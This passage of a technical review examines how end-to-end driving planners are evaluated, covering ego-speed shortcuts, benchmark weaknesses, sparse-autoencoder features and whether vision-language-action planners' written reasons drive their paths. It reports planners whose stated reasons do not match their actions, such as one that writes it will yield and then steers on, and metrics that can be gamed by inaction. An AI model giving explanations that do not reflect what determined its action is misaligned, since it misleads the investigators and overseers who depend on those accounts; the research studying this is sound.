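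The curb measure has its own flaw, because a planner can do well on it by not moving. VAD with its speed set to zero has the lowest curb-collision rate in either table. A planner can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. UniAD's optional final step, which pushes the path away from other road users, reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised curb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

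L2 error is no better at revealing other kinds of misplaced reliance. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* reports an audit of SparseDrive, another planner tested on nuScenes. In some frames, an agent that could not physically have mattered changed the plan as much as a real hazard did. Suppressing all such agents changed the open-loop scores by less than 0.1 m.

### How more input can make a worse driver

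Imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce a human's actions, is prone to this kind of problem. De Haan and colleagues call it causal confusion, and their dashboard light is the standard example. Some inputs cause the human's action, while others are only correlated with it. Past states and actions affect both kinds, so the correlated inputs also predict the action well in recordings, including those held back for testing. Once the network drives, its own actions produce the next inputs, and the old correlations can break.

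To demonstrate this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of networks learning simple control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, they printed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen. The network given the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played the game worse.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form, in which the network learns to repeat the previous action. In their example, a recording of a car at a red light contains 100 decisions to brake while the light is red, followed by 100 to accelerate after it turns green. A network that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once, when the light changes, and scores 99.5% on this recording. Another network, which judges the light from a single image, makes six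 mistakes and scores 97%. On the road, however, the second network sets off after a brief hesitation, while the first never does, because its own last action is always to brake.

A network given a single image usually can't infer what the driver did last, so it has to rely on the traffic light. A second image shows whether the car has moved, which lets the network copy the driver's last action. Engineers can't simply remove the second image, because it also shows how fast other cars are moving. The ego vehicle's speed and acceleration reflect the driver's recent use of the pedals even more directly, and a planner that receives them can copy without using any image.

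Wen and colleagues checked for copying in six simulated robot tasks by predicting each action from the nine before it. In every task, the imitating network's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and the networks with the largest difference tended to perform worst.

### What a false speed can prove

A good planner should take the car's speed into account. A car moving at 5 m/s will cover about five metres in the next second, and even braking at 3 m/s² shortens that by only a metre and a half. If the car were standing still, a sensible path would be much shorter. The zero-speed test would therefore have produced a large error even in a perfect planner that relied on its speed reading, so the 6.16 m error alone is weak evidence against VAD. Gibson and colleagues' trajectory predictors had the same problem because they also computed the path from the current state.

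The false speed is also an unnatural input, since it contradicts what the cameras show. That objection is weaker for a planner that sees several images in succession, because it could in principle detect the contradiction. Current models do not seem good at this. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave vision-language models, which answer questions about images, a false value for the ego vehicle's speed. The models' answers about speed became worse than a random baseline, and showing them five frames instead of one did not help, with one exception.

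Blanking the images is more informative, because a planner that needed to see the traffic should have done much worse without them. But the results are still averaged over scenes, and most scenes on nuScenes required no reaction. Li and colleagues also blanked the images for a version of VAD trained without ego status. Its error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 m and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. This may be mainly because it lost its only source of information about the car's own speed, which can be inferred from a sequence of images. The increases therefore don't establish that VAD uses what it sees of the traffic when it has no ego status.

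The experiments therefore establish that a low L2 error on nuScenes is not evidence that a planner can perceive its surroundings, and that VAD's average path there depends much more on its measured speed than on its cameras. They do not show that VAD would drive into a stopped car. Testing that would require giving VAD its correct speed while changing the hazard.

### Adding a hazard while the speed stays true

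*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a planner that receives camera images and recent ego motion and writes a short explanation before producing a path. The study used pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. The ego vehicle's motion was the same in both scenes and matched the images. At six sites, 58.1% of the planned paths went through the obstacle, and at six others 65.0% did. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because a car or truck parked eight metres ahead left no room to stop.

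A planner that keeps receiving new images might correct itself as it gets closer, so the team also ran closed-loop tests in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. They either stopped a car that was driving ahead of the ego vehicle or let it continue. In 24 scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car. Alpamayo slowed down by about 2 m/s but hit the stopped car in 13 of them. It never hit the moving car.

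This is much better evidence of a dangerous fault than a test with a false speed, though the hazards were still simulated. It shows that the response to an obstacle is too weak, and other tests in the paper suggest that the plan follows ego motion instead. On 120 recordings of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the ego vehicle's past motion changed the length of the planned path about twelve times as much as blanking the cameras did. Steering depended relatively more on the images.

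Another test used 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the ego vehicle's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. A good planner could have produced similar figures, because most of the objects were cars parked at the curb and none required braking.

Cercola and colleagues also examined Senna, a planner that outputs decisions in words. It chose to slow down or stop equally often with and without a hazard (12% of cases), but changing the speed in its input changed how often it braked.

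### Remedies

Leaving out the ego status is the simplest remedy, but it discards information that a driver needs. How the planner learns seems to matter more. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a public planning benchmark. Adding ego status to a planner trained by imitation lowered its score from 61.25 to 54.76. The same addition raised the score of DriveMLP, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, from 78.79 to 90.38. When DriveMLP was trained by imitation instead, ego status lowered its score slightly, from 54.90 to 53.64. Reinforcement learning rewards a planner for the results of its own driving, and copying the last action earns no reward at a green light, which probably explains much of the difference.

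De Haan and colleagues still used imitation learning but searched for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then tested different subsets, either by letting the network act and recording its reward or by asking an expert what to do in the states where the choice of subset changed the network's action most. Testing subsets on a public road would be hard to justify, so applying this method to driving requires a simulator or an expert to query. Wen and colleagues' method needs only recordings. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the imitating network's internal features, and penalised the imitating network when the prediction succeeded. The second network also received the correct next action as input, so the penalty applied only to information about the past that doesn't help choose the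 next action. This improved performance in their robot tasks, but they did not test it on driving.

Two recent remedies change the design of VAD. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaptiveAD, which has two branches. One plans from the scene and builds its bird's-eye view without ego status. The other receives ego status, and a further module combines the two. *CausalVAD* (2026) sorts the internal features of a trained VAD into typical contexts, such as kinds of road layout, and averages over them so that the planner cannot treat a context as a cause, for example by slowing down at every junction because other cars often brake there. Each team compared its network with a version of VAD that it had retrained itself.

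| Network | L2 error, true speed (m) | L2 error, speed set to zero (m) | Increase (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, retrained by Tang and colleagues | 0.61 | 5.54 | 4.93 |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 | 4.08 | 3.61 |
| VAD-tiny, retrained for *CausalVAD* | 0.74 | 6.94 | 6.20 |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 | 4.80 | 4.26 |

The increases are 27% and 31% smaller than for VAD, but all four networks still have errors about nine times as large as before. AdaptiveAD still has a branch that plans from ego status, so some dependence is expected. Its improvement over VAD is clearer at an unrealistic speed of 100 m/s, where its error was 5.06 m against 14.93 m for VAD. CausalVAD's contexts describe objects, roads and other agents but not the ego vehicle's speed, so its smaller increase looks like a side effect. Neither experiment shows that the planner became better at stopping for an obstacle.

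Tang and colleagues also measured what each part of AdaptiveAD contributed. The two branches alone raised the ordinary L2 error from 0.57 to 0.62 m, and the gain in accuracy came from components the team added afterwards. One of these trains the branch without ego status to imitate the features of the branch that has it. The team acknowledges that this could reintroduce information about speed but argues that the effect is negligible.

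Cercola and colleagues corrected Alpamayo's path while the planner was generating it, without changing the planner's parameters. Alpamayo refines random noise into a path in steps, and at each step the correction pushes the path back if it extends beyond a safe stopping point. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that went through the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and every remaining case was at eight metres. In the 24 closed-loop scenes, collisions fell from 13 to none.

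A car on the road does not have exact positions. With the position estimated from Alpamayo's own visual features, the share at the new sites still fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. But the estimator did not transfer from CARLA to the reconstructed scenes. Even after retraining on those scenes, it had trouble telling a stopped car from one moving ahead normally, and a planner that brakes for both would be of little use in traffic.

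### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM was designed to prevent the nuScenes result by leaving out scenes in which constant velocity was nearly good enough and by scoring safety and progress instead of distance from the human's path. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested whether this worked. It took DrivoR, one of the best camera-based planners on NAVSIM, and replaced its view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These "memories" contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the current cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. Another version received a detailed road map instead. All scores run from 0 to 100, and NAVSIM v1 uses a simpler forerunner of the EPDMS.

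| Input to DrivoR | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 (navhard) | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| Ego status and road map | 86.6 | 40.8 | – |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

Ego status alone is no longer enough for a planner to do well on either version of NAVSIM, but a planner that combines it with knowledge of the place scores within three points of one that uses cameras. Löwens and colleagues explain that the ego status at the start of each test comes from a human who had already begun to react. If the human was braking for a red light, the acceleration shows it, and the planner uses its memory of a junction ahead to keep braking. The version with memories also drove more cautiously, which avoids many collisions in a four-second test and loses only some progress.

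Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, removes this help. It has 220 routes, each built around a situation such as another car cutting in. Every route starts from a standstill, and from then on the ego status reflects the planner's own actions. The version with memories completed 9.5% of the routes, compared with 30.5% for the version with cameras. Other camera-based planners do much better than DrivoR on this benchmark, and the best in the comparison completed 66.8%, so the value of seeing the traffic is probably larger than the table suggests.

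The team also ran the NAVSIM v1 networks in RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, on 14 of the same scenes. In open loop, memories scored 87.1 and cameras scored 86.6. In closed loop, over the same short horizon, memories scored 72.3 and cameras scored 88.2. In tests with added road users, memories scored 28.1 and cameras scored 53.8.

Like Ego-MLP's results, these figures are evidence about the benchmarks. The version with memories is a separately trained network, so its success doesn't prove that the camera-based DrivoR ignores traffic. Tang and colleagues tested planners more directly by giving them a false speed on both benchmarks. Setting the speed to zero lowered AdaptiveAD's score from 86.4 to 61.4 on NAVSIM and from 49.47 to 19.91 on Bench2Drive, and VAD's from 81.2 to 51.5 and from 44.35 to 14.63. Halving the speed lowered both planners' NAVSIM scores by less than three points.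 On nuScenes, the same change raised their L2 errors about fivefold, largely because a slower path is far from the human's even when it is safe.

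## Internal features and written reasons in current planners

The false-speed tests changed a planner's input and measured its output, but did not examine the computation in between. Researchers can study that computation by breaking the network's internal activity into features that a person might recognise, or by training the planner to output written reasons before it outputs a path. They then need a further experiment to find out whether the path depends on those features or reasons.

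### Rewriting a network's activity as a few features

At any layer, a network's response to a scene is a list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a single meaning. It might be high for red lights and also for parked trucks, because networks seem to store more features than they have numbers by letting the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. Engineers train it on recorded activity from the driving network, whose own parameters stay fixed. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, define it as follows for a list of activity values $x$:

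$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z,\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns $x$ into a list of features $z$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the activity from the remaining values, so each of its columns is the direction in $x$ that one feature represents. The loss $L$ penalises errors in the rebuilt activity and, through $\lambda$, large feature values. Some versions drop the $\lambda$ term because TopK already keeps the list sparse.

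Without sparsity, the features would be arbitrary. An autoencoder with at least as many features as $x$ has entries could copy $x$ perfectly, and so could another whose features are mixtures of the first one's. When only $k$ features can be active, the autoencoder reconstructs $x$ more accurately if each feature matches a pattern that often occurs by itself, such as a car ahead. Such patterns are more likely to mean something to a person, though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

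Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues applied an autoencoder to a half-size version of Wayformer, Waymo's trajectory predictor. The autoencoder had 49,152 features, of which at most 128 could be active at once and about 27,000 ever activated. They named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most. One feature seemed to represent a slight right turn along the lane, and another might have represented dense traffic. A third activated for only one scenario, which suggests memorisation. The top scenes for feature 6958 all showed left turns, and raising its value bent the predictions to the left regardless of the scene.

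### Removing three features from a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, built autoencoders into GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best. They used NAVSIM data and placed each autoencoder just before the scoring step, so every candidate path has its own list of features. GTRS also predicts a separate score for each part of the NAVSIM benchmark, such as collisions, traffic lights and progress, which lets an engineer see which part a feature affects.

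They named features by their top scenes, as in the Wayformer study, but first grouped those that tend to be active together. One group fired when a car was ahead, and others fired at intersections or on straight roads. They also traced features back to camera pixels and removed inputs one at a time. Removing iPad's rear camera changed no features, so the planner had apparently learned to ignore it. Many features had no clear meaning. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the pixel maps can also mislead, for example when a feature represents the lighting or the ego vehicle's speed rather than an object in the image.

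The study distinguishes how active a feature is from how much it contributes to a particular path's score. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, so the planner had detected that a left turn was possible. But the planner chose to go straight, and the feature lowered that path's score. An engineer who looked only at the most active features would have wrongly listed the markings among the reasons for going straight.

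Motzkus and Bernhard measured each feature's influence directly by replacing it, one feature at a time, with its average value and recording how each predicted score changed. The car-ahead features affected every score, including the one for traffic lights, probably because a close car ahead often means a junction with lights. If so, the model would be relying on a shortcut. The same features had a much larger effect on the collision scores for candidate paths that would have hit the car ahead, as they should.

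Feature 177 lowered several scores at once, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and ran the benchmark again.

| Measure (0 to 1) | Autoencoder inserted | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
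| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |

The result is also better than the 0.524 of the original GTRS without an autoencoder, and it required no retraining. However, some of the gain may not come from removing these three features. The autoencoder reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the planner's activity, yet inserting it lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496. A larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552 with no feature removed, and a smaller one lowered it to 0.418. Small errors in the rebuilt activity can evidently change which candidate path the planner chooses, so the study should have also tested the effect of zeroing three random features.

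The planner also made 16% less progress, and caution raises scores in NAVSIM's short tests, as it did for the planner that drove from memories. A loss of 0.1 in progress lowers the EPDMS of a safe path by only about 0.03. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the altered planner as more conservative, which fits these numbers. It is harder to tell whether the planner is better at judging where the road ends, and shortening all of GTRS's original paths by 16% would help check this. Motzkus and Bernhard also chose the three features for their influence, not for a meaning they had assigned to them, so the repair did not depend on understanding the planner's mistake.

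### Steering a one-camera planner

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a simple planner to study in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. It receives one front camera image, four seconds of ego motion and a route command. It then proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. They trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset that concentrates on rare situations such as roadworks. Their autoencoder converts the 384 numbers that the planner uses to generate and score paths into 384 features, at most 24 of which are active at a time. If the planner stores more than 384 overlapping features, an autoencoder of this size cannot represent each one separately.

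The team looked for features that fire in the same scenes and found four groups, with 161 features in total. They named each group after the 50 scenes that activated it most: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning every scene to its most active group recovered the route command in 98.3% of cases. This result is less impressive because the planner receives the command as an input and feeds it into this same list of numbers. Judging by the accuracy for each command, "straight" was also the correct command in between 78% and 89% of scenes.

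A better test is whether the features depend on the camera image. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with three route commands and two ego histories, and measured how much of the features' variation came from each input. The image accounted for 14% of the variation alone and another 19% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the command and the ego motion, even though the team had designed the planner to limit the ego-status shortcut.

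They also used an image-editing model to change one thing in a scene, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, while keeping the ego motion and command the same. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 were suitable. In one example, the red light changed a few features sharply, and the plan changed from driving on to stopping fully. The editing model sometimes failed by distorting the street or deleting parked cars, and one clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the planned path.

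The team steered the planner by raising one feature at a time, rebuilding the list of numbers and letting the planner continue from there. For each feature, they used the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 of its scenes, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. Raising feature 326 shifted the end of the path sideways in the same direction in 95% of its scenes. Most features had weaker or less specific effects. Of the 340 features that were ever active, 68 scored above 0.1 on the team's measure of control, which combines the size, consistency and selectivity of the effect.

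Finally, the team trained an adapter, a small network that uses the features to correct the planner's scores for its 50 proposals. It reduced the average error of the selected path by 3.44%, or about five centimetres on an error of 1.40 m. An adapter that received the original 384 numbers instead achieved 2.74%, and one with an untrained encoder of the same size, which learned along with the adapter, achieved 2.86%. So about four-fifths of the gain came from adding any adapter, and the sparse features reduced the error by roughly another centimetre. This is some evidence that the features make useful information easier to extract, but not that the planner itself used that information, since its uncorrected scores were worse.

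### Why a feature that steers may not be one the planner uses

Suppose a planner's braking is $2z_A+5z_B$, where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the activations of features $A$ and $B$. In ordinary traffic, $z_A$ varies between 0 and 1 and $z_B$ is always zero, so every difference in braking comes from $A$. In a steering experiment, however, $B$ looks more important, because raising $z_B$ by 1 adds 5 to the braking and raising $z_A$ by 1 adds only 2. Steering shows that later layers would respond to a feature if it were active. To find out whether the planner relies on the feature, an engineer has to know how active it is in ordinary scenes and see what changes there when it is removed or set to its average.

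Feature 137 may be a real example. Raising it has the strongest effect on braking of any feature, but it belongs to the group that fires during fast, straight driving, and the car brakes less than average in that group's top scenes. For each of 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues compared its correlation with braking in unaltered scenes to the change in braking when they raised it. The two had the same sign for 57% of features, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 60% for sideways movement and only 40% for path curvature. Agreement was better among features with large effects, with correlations of 0.43 for braking and 0.69 for sideways movement.

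Engineers would most like to trust the features that responded to red lights, stop signs and added pedestrians. Raising these features changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, and the correlation between their response to these objects and their effect on braking was just 0.17. The paper presents this as alignment between seeing and acting, but the alignment is very weak. Naming a feature "red light" because it responds to red lights does not establish that the planner stops because of it.

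The evidence for the left-turn feature in Wayformer has the same gap. Raising the feature produces left-turn predictions, but nobody set it to zero in scenes where the model correctly predicted a left turn, so other features might have produced the same prediction without it. For the three features in GTRS, this test was done, and removing them changed the driving in ordinary benchmark scenes.

### Planners that write their reasons

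A vision-language-action model is a planner built around a network that handles both images and text. It can describe a scene, state a reason and then output a path. When NVIDIA (2026) launched its Alpamayo family of such models in January, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they would let cars "explain their driving decisions". NVIDIA intended those first models for training smaller ones, not for use in the car. In June, it introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion parameters. The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, from November, is part of an effort to fit these models into a car's own computer, which NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes. The main tests of the written reasons used two earlier versions, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5.

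In Alpamayo, one network writes the reason, then a second network produces the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the second network has access to the first network's internal activity for the images, the ego motion and the text. The second network could therefore compute the path from the images and ego motion alone, without using the text.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether planners rely on their written reasoning. The researchers built a dataset of driving questions and written reasoning from nuPlan recordings, then trained planners with different parts of it left out. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the ego motion and navigation information lowered them a lot. The researchers suggest that written reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan. But a planner trained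 without text may learn another way to plan. To find out whether a particular planner uses its text, researchers have to change the text without retraining the planner.

### Deleting, swapping and reversing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four planners. They let each one write its reason, altered the text, and had the planner produce a path from the altered text with the same images, ego motion and random seed. They made five kinds of change:

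- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swapping in the decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"
- negating it with a fixed template, for example by replacing a stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way is clear

A planner might react to any change of wording, so the team also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. If $a$ is the original path, $a_T$ the path after change $T$ and $a_P$ the path after the paraphrase, the effect is

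$$\Delta_T=\mathcal D(a_T,a)-\mathcal D(a_P,a)$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the average distance between two paths. The table gives this effect in metres. For scale, the last column shows how far the path moved when the team blanked the cameras.

| Planner and test scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
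| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its content mostly does not affect their planned paths. This is expected for ORION, since its path depends on an internal summary and not directly on the written words. With Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the text moves the path no more than paraphrasing it does, but substituting a text with a different decision moves the path by about half a metre on average and its end by about two metres. The text can therefore change Alpamayo-1.5's path, although the planner does not need it to produce its usual path.

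Manalu and colleagues stress that these effects reach only 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison may understate the text's influence, because blanking every camera is a drastic change, while switching from nudging left to nudging right should move the path by only a metre or two. A small response to the text can also be good driving. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone inserts a sentence saying the way is clear, the planner should trust the cameras, even though it would then not be following its written reason.

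The team also compared the direction given in the text of unaltered outputs with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. The test is harder for Alpamayo-1.5 because it often describes small nudges, and a car that nudges left on a road curving right still ends up on the right. Over many scenes, though, such curves should roughly cancel out. Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only one centimetre apart at the median, so its text is almost no help in predicting the direction of its path.

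AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agree about direction, but negating the decision in the text hardly moves the path. Both probably follow from the same images and route command, so their agreement does not show that the path depends on the text.

In a further test, the team digitally removed objects that the planners had named as their reasons (157 for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA). The new texts no longer mentioned the missing objects, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left but kept almost the same path.

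Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found Alpamayo-1.5 even less responsive. When they replaced its reasoning with texts that called for contradictory behaviour, the path did not change. But they tested only one scene, so the average over 349 events in the other study is better evidence. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) across 13 models between a model's path error and its accuracy on questions about cause and effect in traffic, though 13 models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation.

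### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

Developers have used reinforcement learning to try to make a planner's written reasons agree with its path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward that combines the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action, and the quality of the path. *WorkDrive* (2026), a planner for roadworks, receives a higher reward when the manoeuvre it declares matches the curvature of its path. *dVLM-AD* (2025) instead refines text and path together, so that each can influence the other, and reports more reliable agreement than earlier designs. None of these methods specifies whether the reason or the path should change when they disagree, so a planner trained with such a reward can earn it by changing either one.

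Reinforcement learning may have made Alpamayo's path more sensitive to its text. According to Manalu and colleagues, the public version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained without it, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it, and Alpamayo-1.5 responded much more consistently to altered decisions. The two versions may differ in other ways, since NVIDIA (2026) lists support for navigation guidance and varying numbers of cameras among the changes in 1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 was no better than its predecessor at going in the direction it had stated.

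Training a general model to drive may also make it worse at answering questions. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of their questions correctly, compared with 71% for Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model they treat as its base. They suspect the drop comes from rewards that tie the reasoning to recorded paths, because a planner whose reward graded its answers separately lost only two points. This explanation is plausible but rests on four pairs of models. The benchmark also counted unreadable answers as wrong, which could explain why Alpamayo-1.5 scored below the 46% expected from guessing.

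Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough attempt in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. They first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes and found that the paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic model, Pinocchio, to check five links: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They gave their own planner one reward for accurate paths and another for links that Pinocchio rated consistent.

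Pinocchio was trained on American scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones, where all five links were consistent in 61.4% of its outputs. The share was 43.4% when training rewarded only accuracy, and 57.5% when another model compared the reasoning with an expert's. Pinocchio's average path error was 4.32 m, compared with 4.17 m for the accuracy reward alone. The consistency figures may be biased in Pinocchio's favour, because Google's Gemini both labelled its training data and judged the final results. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the links.

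The team also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The path responded suitably in 31.8% of them, about twice the 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. The written reason and the path both responded to the hazard and matched each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the counts are only five scenes and three. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing down.

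Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their method is that consistency between the text and the path, though necessary, does not prove that the path follows from the text. They call reasoning faithful only if changing a step changes everything downstream and the scene affects the path only through the reasoning. Their reward does not test for this, and Alpamayo's design lets the scene affect the path in other ways. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that for firmer guarantees, developers mainly rely on rule-based checks outside the planner.

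### Reading the text after a crash

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of planners that give written reasons for their actions, warns that this text can explain an action after the fact without having determined it. For example, a planner might turn left across an oncoming car and log "Turn left because the oncoming car is turning right." An accident investigator would naturally conclude that the planner wrongly predicted the other car's path, and might recommend more training on cars that go straight on from a right-turn lane. But the planned path may have followed from the ego vehicle's own speed, and the sentence may have had no effect on it. The explanation can then be worse than none if it persuades the investigator to stop looking for the cause, because the recommended training might correct the sentence without changing the dangerous turn.

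The text is still useful evidence about perception. In the object-removal tests, objects that were no longer visible also disappeared from the planners' text, so a reference to a cyclist in the log suggests that the network had detected one. If the car then failed to brake, the fault probably lies in the steps that turn detections into a path. The lack of a reference is much weaker evidence that the network missed the cyclist, because a planner can react to objects that don't appear in its text.

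To find out whether the stated reason affected the planner's output, the investigator has to repeat the experiments on the crash itself. She can rerun the planner with the reason deleted, paraphrased or reversed, and then with the oncoming car removed from the images or the ego speed changed. This requires the original sensor data, the exact version of the network and the random seed. If the company has kept only the written reasons, she cannot test them.

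## What changes when the same driving network is trained again

Training the same network design again on the same recordings produces a different network, so an investigator who reruns a crash needs the exact version involved. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the recordings in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so an engineer can produce a new copy of a network by changing only the seed. The differences between such copies also help engineers judge the effects of changing the training data. If a planner drives worse after an engineer removes some recordings, the removal may be responsible, or the new copy may be worse by chance.

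Let $s$ be a planner's success rate, $D$ the training data and $I$ the random choices during training. The variance of $s$ then has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s)=\mathbb E_D\big[\text{Var}_I(s\mid D)\big]+\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_I[s\mid D]\big)$$

The variation among trained copies of a driving network can be split into the average spread among copies that share the same training data and how much the average copy changes from one training set to another. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) used this decomposition to examine how reliably a planner learns by imitation.

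### Twelve copies of one planner

Their planner, CILRS, receives one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. The team trained it on ten hours of driving in the CARLA simulator by a program that had access to the exact position of everything around the car. They tested it on drives with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. A drive failed if the car had more than a slight collision or ran out of time.

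Across 12 copies of the network trained with different seeds, the team reports a "variance" in success rate of 23% without traffic, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. The unit is unclear. A success rate between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so 42% is not an ordinary variance. If the unit is squared percentage points, the standard deviation in dense traffic is about 6.5 points. But the team also describes the success rate as changing by up to 42%, which would be a far larger effect. If the standard deviation is 6.5 points, chance in the simulator could explain much of the spread, because repeated tests of a single copy in dense traffic, in a new town and new weather, had a standard deviation of 8 points.

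A comparison of two copies gives better evidence that the seed matters. Codevilla and colleagues changed only the seed, and the two copies drove in different styles. In dense traffic, one often ran into the back of other vehicles. It also pressed the throttle harder than the other throughout the test. The second copy completed more drives, but it tended to stop when nothing threatened it and ran out of time more often.

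The spread fell to 4%, 12% and 38% when part of the network started from parameters trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This removed most of the variation on empty roads but little in dense traffic. The remaining differences must come from the layers that still started at random and from the order of the recordings. To compare the network with other planners on an older benchmark, the team used the best of five copies, which favours a planner whose copies vary a lot.

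### Ten times as much data from one town

Training on more data did not consistently improve the copies. Codevilla and colleagues also trained CILRS on 2, 50 and 100 hours of data, with four copies for each amount, and the ten-hour copies did best in most conditions. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for a ten-hour and a 100-hour version.

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, 10 h | Familiar town and weather, 100 h | New town and weather, 10 h | New town and weather, 100 h |
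|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 91 | 55 |
| Regular | 83 | 87 | 57 | 43 |
| Dense | 43 | 42 | 25 | 13 |

In the new town and weather, without traffic, 42% of the 100-hour version's drives ran out of time, compared with 4% for the ten-hour version. The team attributes the timeouts to the shortcut that keeps a stationary car stationary. All the recordings came from one town, so the extra hours added many more examples of waiting but few new kinds of situation. With the extra data, the share of lights the planner crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in familiar conditions but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

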